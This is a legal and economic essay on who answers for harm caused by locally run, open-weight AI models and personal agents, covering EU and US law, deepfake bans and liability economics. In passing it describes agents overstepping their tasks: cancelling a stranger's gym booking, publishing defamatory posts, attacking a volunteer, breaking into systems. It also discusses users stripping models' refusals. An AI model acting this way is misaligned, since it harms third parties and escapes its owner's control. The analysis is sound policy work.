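People often try to settle these questions by analogy. A personal agent resembles a dog in that it acts by itself and its owner has to answer for the damage. An owner who knows that a dog is unpredictable keeps it on a lead, and limits on what an agent can send or publish serve much the same purpose. But a dog behaves much the same from day to day, so its owner can learn what to expect, whereas an agent may act differently after reading a single email. An agent can also hurt someone on another continent while its owner is asleep, and a stranger can alter how an agent behaves and send copies of it to thousands of homes.

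Responsibility for a locally run AI model can be divided between user and maker partly as it is for a car. A driver is to blame for speeding, the manufacturer is to blame for faulty brakes, and a person who removes their own brakes can't blame the manufacturer. But nothing like a number plate identifies the model behind a phishing email, its user needn't have passed a test, and its developer can't recall the weights. A person who alters a model can also offer it to the whole world, while removing the brakes from one car leaves other cars unchanged.

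Lock-picking tools are the comparison that best suits Weidmann's view. Locksmiths and hobbyists use them as well as burglars, and few people would blame a shop for selling them unless it knew that a customer was planning a burglary. But picks are useless without skill, and a burglar has to open locks in person, one at a time. A capable agent supplies much of the skill itself and can try thousands of targets in a night. A developer that publishes weights also never meets the people who download them, so it can't turn away someone who talks about robbing a house, as a shopkeeper could.

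## What the law asks of users and suppliers

Someone who runs an assistant at home has almost no duties under AI-specific laws, because those laws mostly regulate businesses. They must still obey general criminal and civil law. Suppliers have more duties, but many depend on whether the supplier acts commercially, and a volunteer who gives away a modified model often doesn't.

### Private use under the EU AI Act

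The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on providers, which supply AI systems and models, and on deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". A separate clause in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) exempts individuals from a deployer's obligations when their use is purely personal.

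CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives a company that rolls out Microsoft's Copilot to its staff as an example of a deployer. An accountant who works alone at home and runs a local model on clients' files is also a deployer. A paid novelist who uses a modified model for a thriller probably is too, but someone who uses one to write thrillers for fun is not. The classification depends on the purpose of the use, not on where the computer is or how dangerous the model might be. Lawmakers recognised in the European Commission's *Recital 13* that a system can affect people other than its deployer, but they kept the exclusion for personal use.

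The exclusion makes less difference than it seems, because the Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a general assistant is not usually one of them. Even a professional deployer of an ordinary assistant has few duties beyond helping its staff understand AI and labelling deepfakes.

Data protection law has a similar exclusion for personal and household activity, which the EU's Court of Justice has read narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court held that the exclusion did not cover a Swedish woman who had put details about her parish colleagues on an open web page. An owner whose agent posts a stranger's details publicly could therefore be subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the owner has no duties under the AI Act.

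### Crimes and intent

A fraudster who uses a local model to write scam emails commits the same crime as one who writes them by hand. The same is true of threats, stalking and extortion. Removing a model's refusals is not generally a crime, although prosecutors could use it as evidence of what the user was planning.

Criminal law deals less well with accidents, because most serious offences require intent or knowledge. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The man whose agent cancelled another customer's gym place had asked only whether it could move him up the list. Under a law like the American one, a prosecutor would struggle to show that he intended the cancellation. It would be much easier to convict someone who saw an agent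 break into one system and then told it to carry on.

### Sexual images made at home

Lawmakers have gone furthest on sexual images, but their laws differ on whether making and keeping such an image is a crime. This difference matters for local software because users can make images without any company seeing them.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The new clauses, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), ban use of a system only where "the deployer" uses it for the purpose of making such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

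Someone who makes these images at home for private reasons is not a deployer, so on a literal reading the AI Act doesn't punish them. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, cover deployers who get round a system's safeguards, but they don't extend the definition of a deployer to private users. A court might still read the ban more broadly, since its opening words prohibit "the use of an AI system" without specifying who the user is. There appears to be no ruling on this yet. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

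A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise publishing manipulated sexual images where this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to criminalise making an image that nobody else sees, although they may choose to.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including one generated with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. For a generated image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The Act covers publication and threats to publish, so it doesn't apply to someone who makes an image on a home computer and keeps it private.

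England and Wales are stricter. It has been a crime there since January 2024 to share such an image without consent, and since February 2026 to create one or ask someone else to. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also made it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator designed for child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. This kind of offence is useful against local software because police may find the tool on a computer even if its owner has deleted the images. In January 2026, ministers said they would use the same legislation to ban tools for digitally undressing adults.

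American constitutional law may protect some of what British law forbids. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors charged the Wisconsin man whose laptop held more than 13,000 generated images with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to a minor. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The other charges went ahead, and prosecutors appealed against the dismissal.

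The ruling is narrow. It concerned images of children who don't exist, and possessing abuse images of real children is still a crime, even at home. It also left the production charge in place, and anyone who generates an image on their own computer has produced it. As a trial court's decision, it doesn't bind other courts.

### Negligence and the defence that the AI acted alone

When nobody intended the harm, the victim's usual claim is negligence. Broadly, the victim must show that the user owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

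In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person fails to take reasonable care if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose that each year an approval step takes $20 worth of an agent owner's time and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost a stranger $50,000. The expected loss is $50, so a reasonable owner would leave the step on. Courts seldom have figures this neat, but the comparison explains why switching off a cheap safeguard that the software recommended would look bad for an owner.

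However, American and English courts generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial harm between strangers. The gym customer who lost a place and the Fedora volunteers who lost working hours would probably recover nothing, even if they could prove carelessness.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil case in the state by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that the victim was partly at fault. Under this law, the matplotlib operator could not blame the agent, but could still claim that an attack on a volunteer was unforeseeable. A judge might well reject that claim because an agent with a public blog and instructions not to ask first was likely to offend somebody.

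Other courts may reach the same result without a special statute. The security expert Bruce Schneier describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada called its chatbot a "separate legal entity" and lost. His *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. That principle is easy to apply to an airline's customer service but harder to apply to a home user whose agent does something far outside its task, since employers aren't always liable for what human staff do on their own account.

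### What the EU requires of model developers

The AI Act has separate rules for finished systems and for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

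A provider that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence, and publishes details of the model's architecture and use, can skip the first two of those duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow the licence to include reasonable safety restrictions, but not a ban on commercial use. The remaining duties, the copyright policy and the data summary, do little to stop misuse.

The duties that concern safety apply to models with "systemic risk", and open-weight models get no exemption from them. The provider must test the model, including with adversarial methods, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each token of text. A model with 30 billion weights would therefore cross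 the line at about 56 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 56 trillion

Many models that fit on a gaming card probably fall below this threshold, so their developers have no duty under the Act to test what an altered version could do. The largest open-weight models are much more likely to cross it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it seems unlikely to choose a small model that is good at writing scams.

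### When a modifier becomes a provider

A person who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider, with duties that cover only the modification. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a developer trained that 30-billion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Someone modifying the model would become a provider if the modification took 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Retraining it on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 1.8 × 10^18, less than a six-hundred-thousandth of that threshold. By this measure, practically nobody who removes a model's refusals becomes a provider.

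The threshold is suited to detecting changes to what a model can do, which tend to take a lot of computing, but not the removal of safeguards. The guidelines treat it only as an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model increases systemic risk, however little computing it took.

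Different rules apply to someone who modifies the model and packages it as a finished system. The Act mostly exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences, but not from the transparency rules or the ban on sexual imagery. A company that supplies a free image generator must therefore mark its output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect, though the user of a local copy may be able to remove the mark.

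### The sexual-image ban and open releases

For suppliers, the ban covers systems intended to make the forbidden images and systems that foreseeably make them because they lack reasonable safeguards. According to the European Union's recitals, developers should take into account foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards "without significant technical modification". If someone reports a circumvention, developers should take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how they released it.

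That wording seems to exempt a developer whose image model produces such pictures only after someone retrains it. But once a specialist has retrained the model, which might take a week, an ordinary user can download the result in minutes. If that download counts as easy circumvention, developers of open-weight image models would need safeguards that are much harder to remove than most of today's.

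Many systems wouldn't raise this difficulty, because they have hardly any safeguards to remove. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked, and that only 3% had any moderation.

The ban may still miss volunteers who upload image models, because a supplier places a system on the market only if it acts "in the course of a commercial activity". Supplying a system for free can count as commercial. A website that sells generated nudes plainly meets this test, but a hobbyist who shares an image model may not. In October 2026, before the ban took effect, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommended in *Targeted and Ignored* that it also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They had found that about one in six women in the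 European Parliament appeared in, or had some association with, deepfake pornography.

Enforcement is difficult even against commercial websites. Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) describes a service that requires only an email address and gives new users their first few images free. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular sites of this kind were still accessible in the first day or so after the ban began, though that is too early to judge the law.

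### The EU's new product liability rules

The AI Act lets authorities fine suppliers but doesn't compensate victims. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets a person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, so it won't apply to the versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro released earlier. The 1985 directive still governs those, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

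The new directive allows compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. Financial loss and invasion of privacy don't trigger liability on their own. A pensioner who loses savings to a scam email therefore has no claim under the directive, nor does someone whose reputation is damaged by an agent. Someone whose agent destroys family photographs might have a claim, unless a free backup exists.

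A volunteer who supplies free and open-source software outside a commercial activity is exempt. According to the European Union's recitals, putting such software on an open repository doesn't count as placing it on the market. If a company builds the volunteer's software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that software.

The exemption is less certain to cover a company that gives a model away. Free supply can still be commercial, as when a manufacturer hands out products in a sponsorship campaign, and a technology company may publish weights to attract customers to its paid services. The directive describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and often the training code, so a court might find that they don't qualify as open source. It might also hold that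 weights alone are information, which the directive does not cover, and that only the program running them is a product.

Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a danger and changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. A business that removes a model's refusals and sells the result could easily meet this test. A hobbyist who gives away such a model would not be liable, because they don't supply it commercially.

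The phrase about foresight could leave developers with more liability if they test how their models might be modified. OpenAI tested what gpt-oss could do without its refusals before releasing it. If a developer does this with a future model, someone who modifies it could argue that the change was foreseen in the developer's risk assessment and so was not substantial. The developer might then remain the only manufacturer, while one that never tested could pass liability to the modifier. A court could avoid this result by reading "foreseen" to mean that the manufacturer had planned for the change and made it safe.

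The original developer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. But this defence fails if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which under the directive includes one that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Open licences expressly permit modification, so a victim could argue that the developer consented to everything its licensees did. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. A general permission to modify goes further than that but falls short of approving a particular change.

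If a product was already defective, another person's misuse doesn't reduce what its manufacturer owes the victim. A developer can't contract out of this liability, and a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. When the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect if the claimant shows that it is likely. This would help a claimant who can't explain why a model behaved as it did.

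These easier rules of proof don't extend to claims based on fault, such as negligence. In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have required companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Victims of fraud or defamation must therefore rely on whatever help national law gives them in proving their case.

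### Negligence and defective design in American law

American victims can sue a developer for negligence or defective design, mostly under state law. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. A claimant might argue that the developer should have filtered the training data or delayed the release. The developer would reply that filtering does little against fraud and that a hosted model is a different product with different uses.

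The claimant must first persuade the court that a model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a teenager who died by suicide pursue product claims over the design of a chatbot app. The parties later settled. The company ran that service itself, so the decision is of little help in cases about downloaded weights that strangers have altered.

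Older cases about machinery are a closer match. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because it had no duty to make the safety features impossible to defeat. A developer whose model originally refused dangerous requests could make the same argument. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a safety feature.

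A warning helps a user who doesn't know the danger, such as a worker at a machine, but not the target of a fraudster who removed the refusals on purpose. Trained refusals are also much easier to remove than a machine's steel guard. A court might therefore decide that a developer who relied on refusals alone had never made the design safe.

Deliberate misuse also raises a problem of causation. A criminal's choice often ends the supplier's liability, but not when the supplier's conduct was careless because it risked that crime. A shop that sells a gun to a customer who has just announced a plan to commit murder can't avoid liability by blaming the murderer. A developer that publishes model weights has no such knowledge of its users. A claimant would have a stronger case by showing that the model gave criminals a serious new ability, that the developer's tests had revealed it, and that the developer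 could have released the model more safely.

### Hosts and licence terms

Hosts have stronger legal protection than developers. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. A host such as Hugging Face could argue that an uploaded model is such information. A claimant might answer that a model is a working product and that the complaint concerns its design, not anything the host published. No court appears to have settled whether Section 230 covers model weights. Section 230 does not protect hosts from federal criminal charges.

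Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provides. A developer is less likely to be able to rely on it for text that its own model writes, because the model may not count as somebody else. When the model runs on a user's computer, the developer also isn't operating an online service for that conversation. Section 230 then seems a poor fit, and the developer would have to rely on ordinary defences, such as arguing that it didn't cause the harm.

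*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) also makes it harder to hold a host liable for assisting a user's crime. The Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use their services like everyone else. A host that promoted a model for fraud would be easier to hold liable than one that only stored it among millions of others.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for illegal content until they know about it, after which they must act quickly to remove it. An image model that breaches the new ban might itself count as illegal content. If so, Hugging Face would have to remove the model or risk liability once it received a detailed complaint. An ordinary language model without refusals is not illegal just because someone could misuse it. Shultz and colleagues point out that EU law gives platforms no fixed deadline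 for removing sexual deepfakes, whereas American and British law now require removal within 48 hours. Those deadlines apply to images on platforms, not to copies on private computers.

Licence terms can divide risk between a developer and a user, but they can't take away the rights of a stranger who never agreed to them. Many licences supply the model "as is", without a promise that it works, and some forbid uses such as fraud. These terms may defeat a user's claim against the developer, within the limits of consumer law. They also let the developer argue that it told people not to misuse the model. A developer could in theory sue a user who breaks the terms, but it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, and the developer would rarely learn about private misuse. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone who is already willing to commit fraud.

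### The American preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration wants to use liability for much of what Europe does through regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new rules.

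In principle, liability has an advantage over regulation for open-weight models because it makes developers consider harms that only they may know about, whereas a regulator has to decide in advance which releases are too dangerous. But this works only if courts would hold the developer liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In October, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposed three changes to make AI companies responsible for what their systems do. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

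The gaps are wider with a local assistant. If an agent breaks into a company from OpenAI's computers, OpenAI has logs of what happened and controlled the agent throughout. If an agent does the same from a private computer, the user can say that the break-in was unforeseeable, the developer can blame the modifier, and the modifier can point out that they never saw the agent. A court might reject all three arguments, but the victim would first have to pay lawyers to bring the case.

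Members of Congress have proposed ways to make it easier to sue developers, as Stanciuc also reports. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable unless they reasonably limit how well their models can hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a court would have to decide whether refusals that users can remove count as a reasonable limit. Trahan's strict liability avoids that question, but it would burden open-weight developers most, since they can't correct a copy after release. Some would probably stop publishing weights, and supporters and critics of the draft would disagree about whether that was good.

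### A modified model that defames a neighbour

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model in January 2027. A volunteer removes its refusals and uploads the result for free. A hobbyist in Germany downloads this version and connects it to an agent that posts local news on a neighbourhood forum. The agent names a neighbour and writes that he was convicted of stealing parcels. The claim is false, and the hobbyist hadn't read the post before it appeared.

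The neighbour's best claim is against the hobbyist. Under German civil law, the neighbour can demand that the hobbyist remove the statement and not repeat it, without having to prove fault. Damages require fault, but the hobbyist was careless to let an agent publish accusations about named people without reading them first. German courts award money for injury to reputation only when the injury is serious, and a false claim of a criminal conviction may well be serious enough.

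A criminal case against the hobbyist would be weaker. German law punishes people for spreading damaging claims they can't prove, but only if they meant to make the claim or accepted that they might. The hobbyist didn't know what the agent had written. If they leave the post up after the neighbour complains, they can no longer use that defence for anything that happens after the complaint.

The hobbyist is a private user, so has no deployer duties under the AI Act. But anyone on the internet can read the post, so the GDPR probably applies under *Lindqvist*. The neighbour could then ask for the false information to be erased and claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. Schneier describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court regarded the summaries as an expression of the company's own business and rejected the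 argument that readers know to distrust AI. Although the ruling concerned a search company, a person who gives an agent an account to post from has similar difficulty arguing that its words are someone else's.

The volunteer is probably not liable. They aren't a provider of a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, and the Product Liability Directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity. It is also unclear whether the modification caused the harm, because an unmodified model can also invent a criminal record. The case would be different if the hobbyist had asked for a smear that the original model would have refused to write. Even then, German law treats someone as an accomplice only if they knowingly helped commit the wrong, and the volunteer had never heard of the neighbour.

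The company has more money and more duties, but the neighbour has few grounds to sue it. The Product Liability Directive does not cover damage to reputation. If the neighbour developed a medically recognised illness after the accusation, they could try a product claim, but the company would argue that the modification caused the defect or that false words are information, not a product. For the second argument, it could cite a 2021 Court of Justice ruling that a column with wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The neighbour would answer that the company did not sell a column and that its software composed the falsehood. A negligence claim would need evidence that a careful developer would have prevented this kind of error.

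Hugging Face stored the model but never had the statement, so it has nothing to remove if someone complains about the post. The neighbourhood forum published the statement, and once the neighbour reports the post, the forum must act quickly or risk losing its protection under the Digital Services Act. Reporting the post may be the quickest remedy for someone who mainly wants the accusation removed.

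| Party | What no court appears to have decided |
|---|---|
| Hobbyist | How much checking a private person must do before an agent publishes something |
| Volunteer | Whether removing refusals can breach a duty to strangers whom users later harm |
| Developer | Whether an open licence counts as consent to a dangerous modification, and whether a model's false text is a product defect or mere information |
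| Maker of the agent framework | Whether it is a design defect to let an agent publish without approval by default |
| Model host | Whether a complaint about one harmful use obliges it to act against the model |

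## Who bears the loss when no one can be made to pay

The neighbour in the German example could win €10,000 from the hobbyist in court and never receive it if the hobbyist has no savings or steady income. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a loss, but the victim bears the loss until somebody pays.

To get compensation, a victim has to find whoever is responsible, bring them before a court with jurisdiction over them, prove the case and collect the money. A local assistant makes the responsible person harder to find because no provider has logs linking a harmful message to an account. The matplotlib operator never gave a name, and SentinelLABS couldn't even tell what kind of network some exposed servers were on. The person who modified the model may have left only a username. A fraudster may also live in a country whose courts won't enforce a foreign judgment.

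Many private users are also judgment-proof, which means they can't pay the damages a court would award. Few lawyers will sue someone who has no insurance and little property, so even a victim with a strong claim may never get to court.

Economists used to treat "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating people who can't pay from people nobody catches, because the two problems affect behaviour differently. The distinction also matters for remedies, since a register of AI agents might identify a student whose agent defamed someone but wouldn't give the student any money to pay damages.

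### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them (see the survey by Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). One way to do this is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the harm whenever doing so costs less than the loss.

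*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned this into a test for courts. The judge decides only which party was best placed to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost and to act on that judgment, and that party pays. Under Learned Hand's formula for negligence, the judge weighs the precaution against its cost directly.

With local assistants, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, known as the cheapest cost avoider, depends on the harm. The owner of an agent can limit how many messages it sends, and the maker of the agent framework can set that limit for everyone by default. In the gym case, the cheapest cost avoider was probably the supplier of the booking software. Banks may be best placed to stop a suspicious payment. The model's developer is the cheapest cost avoider mainly for dangers it can remove before release, such as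 specialised knowledge about biological weapons.

The thief has usually disappeared after a fraud, so either the bank or the defrauded pensioner has to bear the loss, even though making the bank pay can seem unfair because it has done less wrong than the thief.

### Care and activity

Unlike negligence, strict liability makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If people can pay for the harm they cause, both rules give them a reason to take care, but only strict liability makes them consider how much of the risky activity to do.

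In Shavell's driving example, careful drivers don't pay under negligence for the accidents that still happen, so they have no financial reason to skip an unnecessary trip. Likewise, someone who has taken every reasonable precaution with a personal agent can run ten agents day and night, and strangers bear the remaining risk. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

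American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (2018), Shavell argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake. That requirement would matter for personal agents, because they become harder to call uncommon as more people run them, even as the total harm grows.

But strict liability works well only if the person who causes the harm can pay for it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 has the same financial reason to avoid a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have. They may therefore take too little care and do too much of the risky activity.

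### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An assistant with access to a business network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500,000 of harm to strangers, so the expected harm is $500. A precaution that removes the risk for $100 is worth taking, because it costs a fifth of the expected harm it prevents.

The user can pay at most $20,000, the value of their assets. If victims can always trace the user, the user's expected payment is $20, a thousandth of that. If victims can trace the user only half the time, this falls to $10. A user who thinks only about money won't spend $100 to avoid either amount.

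Better tracing doesn't solve the problem here because it only raises the expected payment from $10 to $20. The precaution would pay for itself only if the user had at least $100,000 in assets, or $200,000 if victims could trace them only half the time. But many people take care because they don't want to hurt anyone, or because they fear prison or disgrace.

Negligence sometimes works better than strict liability for users with few assets. Suppose another precaution costs $15 and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it reduces the user's expected payment from $20 to $10, so the user would spend $15 to save $10. Under negligence, a user who takes this precaution has been reasonably careful and owes nothing, so the same $15 saves the full $20. Shavell found that this effect holds generally. Strict liability could therefore lead some private users with few assets to take less care than they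 would under negligence.

### What changes if a supplier is liable

Now suppose that 10,000 people use the assistant in this way, and that its developer is liable for all the harm and can afford to pay. The expected harm is $5 million. Building in the precaution at $100 per user would cost $1 million, so the developer would build it in. It would probably cost much less, since a developer can write software once and copy it for almost nothing.

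But users can remove the precaution. If half of them do, $2.5 million of expected harm remains, and the developer's only sure way to avoid paying for it is to withhold the weights.

A company that sells a product can pass the cost of liability on to its customers. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers under strict liability raise their fares by the expected cost of accidents, so people take fewer taxis. An assistant without the precaution would cost $500 more, and people who valued it at less than that would not buy it.

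The developer of an openly licensed model couldn't collect $500 from each user, because anyone who paid for a copy could give it to everyone else. The developer would have to pay victims out of other income, offer the model only as a hosted service, or not release it. Meta or Amazon might be able to afford the payments, but a university laboratory probably couldn't.

Society loses from a model being kept private only if the model's benefits would have exceeded its harm. If hospitals, researchers and small firms would gain $20 million from a free model, a developer that faces $5 million in liability and earns nothing will still keep it private, and society loses $15 million. If the benefits would be only $1 million, keeping the model private is the right result, but a developer with no liability might publish it anyway. Liability makes developers consider the harm from a free release, but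 it doesn't reward them for benefits they can't charge for. Subsidies for useful open models could correct this, though somebody would have to decide which models deserve them.

If the distributor is liable instead, it can't install the precaution on users' computers, but it can refuse models that advertise attacks, label modified models clearly or limit downloads to identified users. At $500 of expected liability per download, it would probably stop accepting uploads from volunteers, because it earns little from them and can't check them all. That would remove many harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Some people would still get copies from small sites whose owners are as judgment-proof as the users.

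### Who would pay under each remedy

| Remedy | Who would pay | Whom it would help most | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict developer liability | Developers, and customers of their paid services | Victims of a disaster involving a large company's model | Victims who can't identify the model |
| Compulsory insurance for users | Owners of assistants | Victims of accidents with honest owners | Victims of fraudsters and uninsured owners |
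| Compensation fund | AI companies, insurers or taxpayers | Victims of unknown or penniless users | Victims whose kind of loss the fund excludes |
| Duties on distributors | Hosts and the people who upload to them | People whom casual misusers might otherwise harm | Victims of people who already have a copy |
| Traceable agent identities | Owners, and sites that check identities | Victims of agents on sites that require them | Victims of agents that pose as humans |
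| Stronger defences | Banks, software suppliers and likely victims | Targets of fraud and hacking | People hurt by something an agent publishes |

### Proposals to make developers pay

The fullest American proposal on liability for large AI disasters is *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over any 12 months. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving that model or a modified version. The bill exempts distributors and users from this new liability but leaves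 other claims against them in place.

It would help the victims of an epidemic, but not Shambaugh or the gym customer. A pensioner who lost savings would probably get nothing either, even if frauds committed with one model totaled more than $1 billion in a year, because stolen money may not count as property damage. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 30 billion weights would need about 560 trillion tokens of training text to reach that threshold, so most assistants that fit on a gaming card would fall outside the bill.

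The threshold is a reasonable answer to small developers who fear that liability would drive them out of business. But a developer large enough to cross it may still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. A young AI company with $100 million would have the same weak incentive to prevent such damage, and its victims would recover at most a small part of their losses.

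Bills in Congress cover smaller harms. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would let victims and federal and state attorneys general sue developers. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the act includes strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would cover claims by third parties. The Hawley–Murphy bill would also cover people who operate agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as imposing both civil and criminal liability for hacking. The threat of prison deters users who have no money to lose in a civil case, but prosecutors still have to find them.

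Several members of the European Parliament want new liability rules after the Commission withdrew its proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed one of them, Brando Benifei. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, says the AI Act already deals with the risks of autonomous agents. Much of the debate is about incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are easy to find and can pay, so it does little to settle what should happen when an anonymous person runs the agent.

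### Developers outside the jurisdiction

Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and a law that American or European courts can't enforce there would mainly burden domestic developers. Users could switch to a foreign model, which would leave victims no safer and with no domestic developer to sue.

According to its Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to name an agent in a public registry to accept legal papers before making its system available in the United States. If the developer didn't, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it from deploying the system. The agent would give plaintiffs someone to serve with a lawsuit, but needn't have any money to pay damages. A court order also can't remove model weights from computers that already have them.

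A government could instead require foreign developers to deposit money or buy insurance before American hosts could distribute their models. This would give victims a source of compensation, but it would be hard on small foreign laboratories, and users could easily avoid the requirement by downloading from a host abroad.

### Insurance

Insurance can compensate a victim even when the user is poor, but users have little reason to buy it. In the invented example, a fair premium for full cover is $500 for a user who doesn't take the precaution, and $480 of that would cover losses the user could never have paid. A government that wanted users to be insured would therefore have to make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for cars.

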